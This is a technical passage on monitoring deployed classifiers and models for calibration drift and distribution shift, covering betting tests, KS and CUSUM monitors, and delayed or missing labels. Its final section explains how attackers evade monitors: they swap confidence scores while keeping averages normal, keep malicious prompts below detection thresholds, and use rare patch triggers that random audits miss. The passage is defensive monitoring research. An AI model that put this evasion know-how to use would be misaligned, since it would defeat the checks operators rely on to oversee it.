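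Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals but was trained without planes or birds. The chart gave no signal during 3,500 images without them, and its first signal came 32 images after they began to appear. Only two of the four versions tested gave a signal, because the other two detect errors in the opposite direction. An operator who doesn't know what kind of error to expect should run several charts. Franck and colleagues also advise finding the cause of a signal before recalibrating.

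Betting tests can also use unlabelled scores, by betting on where each new score ranks among the old ones. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a weakness of tests that keep adding new scores to the reference sample. After a shift, the sample fills with shifted scores, which then start to look normal.

When the reference sample stays fixed, the position of one new score changes the odds for the next. With 99 reference scores, the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around them. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the chance that the next score lands there rises from 1/100 to 2/101. A test that ignores this overstates the evidence from repeats and raises too many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) derives the exact chances and adjusts the test's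 bets to match. It also proves that the size of the reference sample limits how reliably any test of this kind can detect a shift, since the sample may have been unusual.

Being able to check a betting test at any time may make it slower to detect a shift. When Leong gave a betting test and the KS monitor the same 500 reference scores, the betting test needed 35.7 inputs on average to detect a shift and the KS monitor needed 27.5.

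### Late and missing labels

In the streaming example, the operator learns only after 37 days whether a subscriber has left, so even a perfect test of calibration would be more than a month behind. The delay also complicates betting, because the operator has to place new bets before the old ones settle. For inflation forecasts made three periods ahead, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) proposes splitting the forecasts into three series, each made up of every third forecast, then testing each series separately and combining the results. The simple guarantee that Ville's inequality gives does not carry over to the combined total.

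The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a lender issues 1,000 three-year loans, and in the first year 100 borrowers default and 150 repay early. At that point, 40% of the loans with a known outcome have defaulted, although the final rate for all 1,000 might be little above 10%. The lender can avoid this error by comparing the loans issued each month with how older loans had performed at the same age.

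Operators never learn the outcomes of some cases. If a lender's model gives rejected applicants a 30% chance of default and the true figure has fallen to 10%, the lender can't discover this from its records, which cover only accepted applicants. The most direct solution is to accept a random 2% of the applicants it would normally reject and count each of them 50 times when checking calibration, but some of those loans will lose money.

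A screening classifier has the same gap if people review only the requests it flags, since they see its false alarms but not its misses. Checking a random sample of the unflagged requests costs less than making risky loans, but it finds few misses because they are rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed 100 harmful ones among the roughly 989,000 it let through, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

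### Attackers who keep the averages normal

An attacker can ruin calibration without changing the overall accuracy or average confidence shown on a dashboard. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. An attacker alters the inputs so that the two groups swap confidence scores but keep the same answers. Accuracy and average confidence both stay at 75%, and the distribution of scores is unchanged. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.3, and the more confident answers are now the less accurate ones. A KS test on the scores would find nothing, and neither would an audit that compares only overall accuracy with average confidence. An audit that checks accuracy at each confidence score would find the problem quickly, since only about 30 of every 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9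 would be right, instead of 45.

Attackers can also avoid detection by keeping their prompts to a small share of traffic. In one of Leong's simulations, the KS monitor detected unusual prompts at least 80% of the time only when they made up 20% or more of the traffic. A CUSUM chart reached that detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 inputs. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms almost constantly in one run and was barely affected in another, so its reliability is unclear.

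Random audits have trouble detecting rare attacks too. The attack on test-time adaptation that used a small patch as a trigger barely changed the overall mix of predicted labels. If 0.1% of a service's images contained such a patch, a random audit of 400 would include none of them 67% of the time, and one or two extra errors would rarely be enough to raise the alarm.
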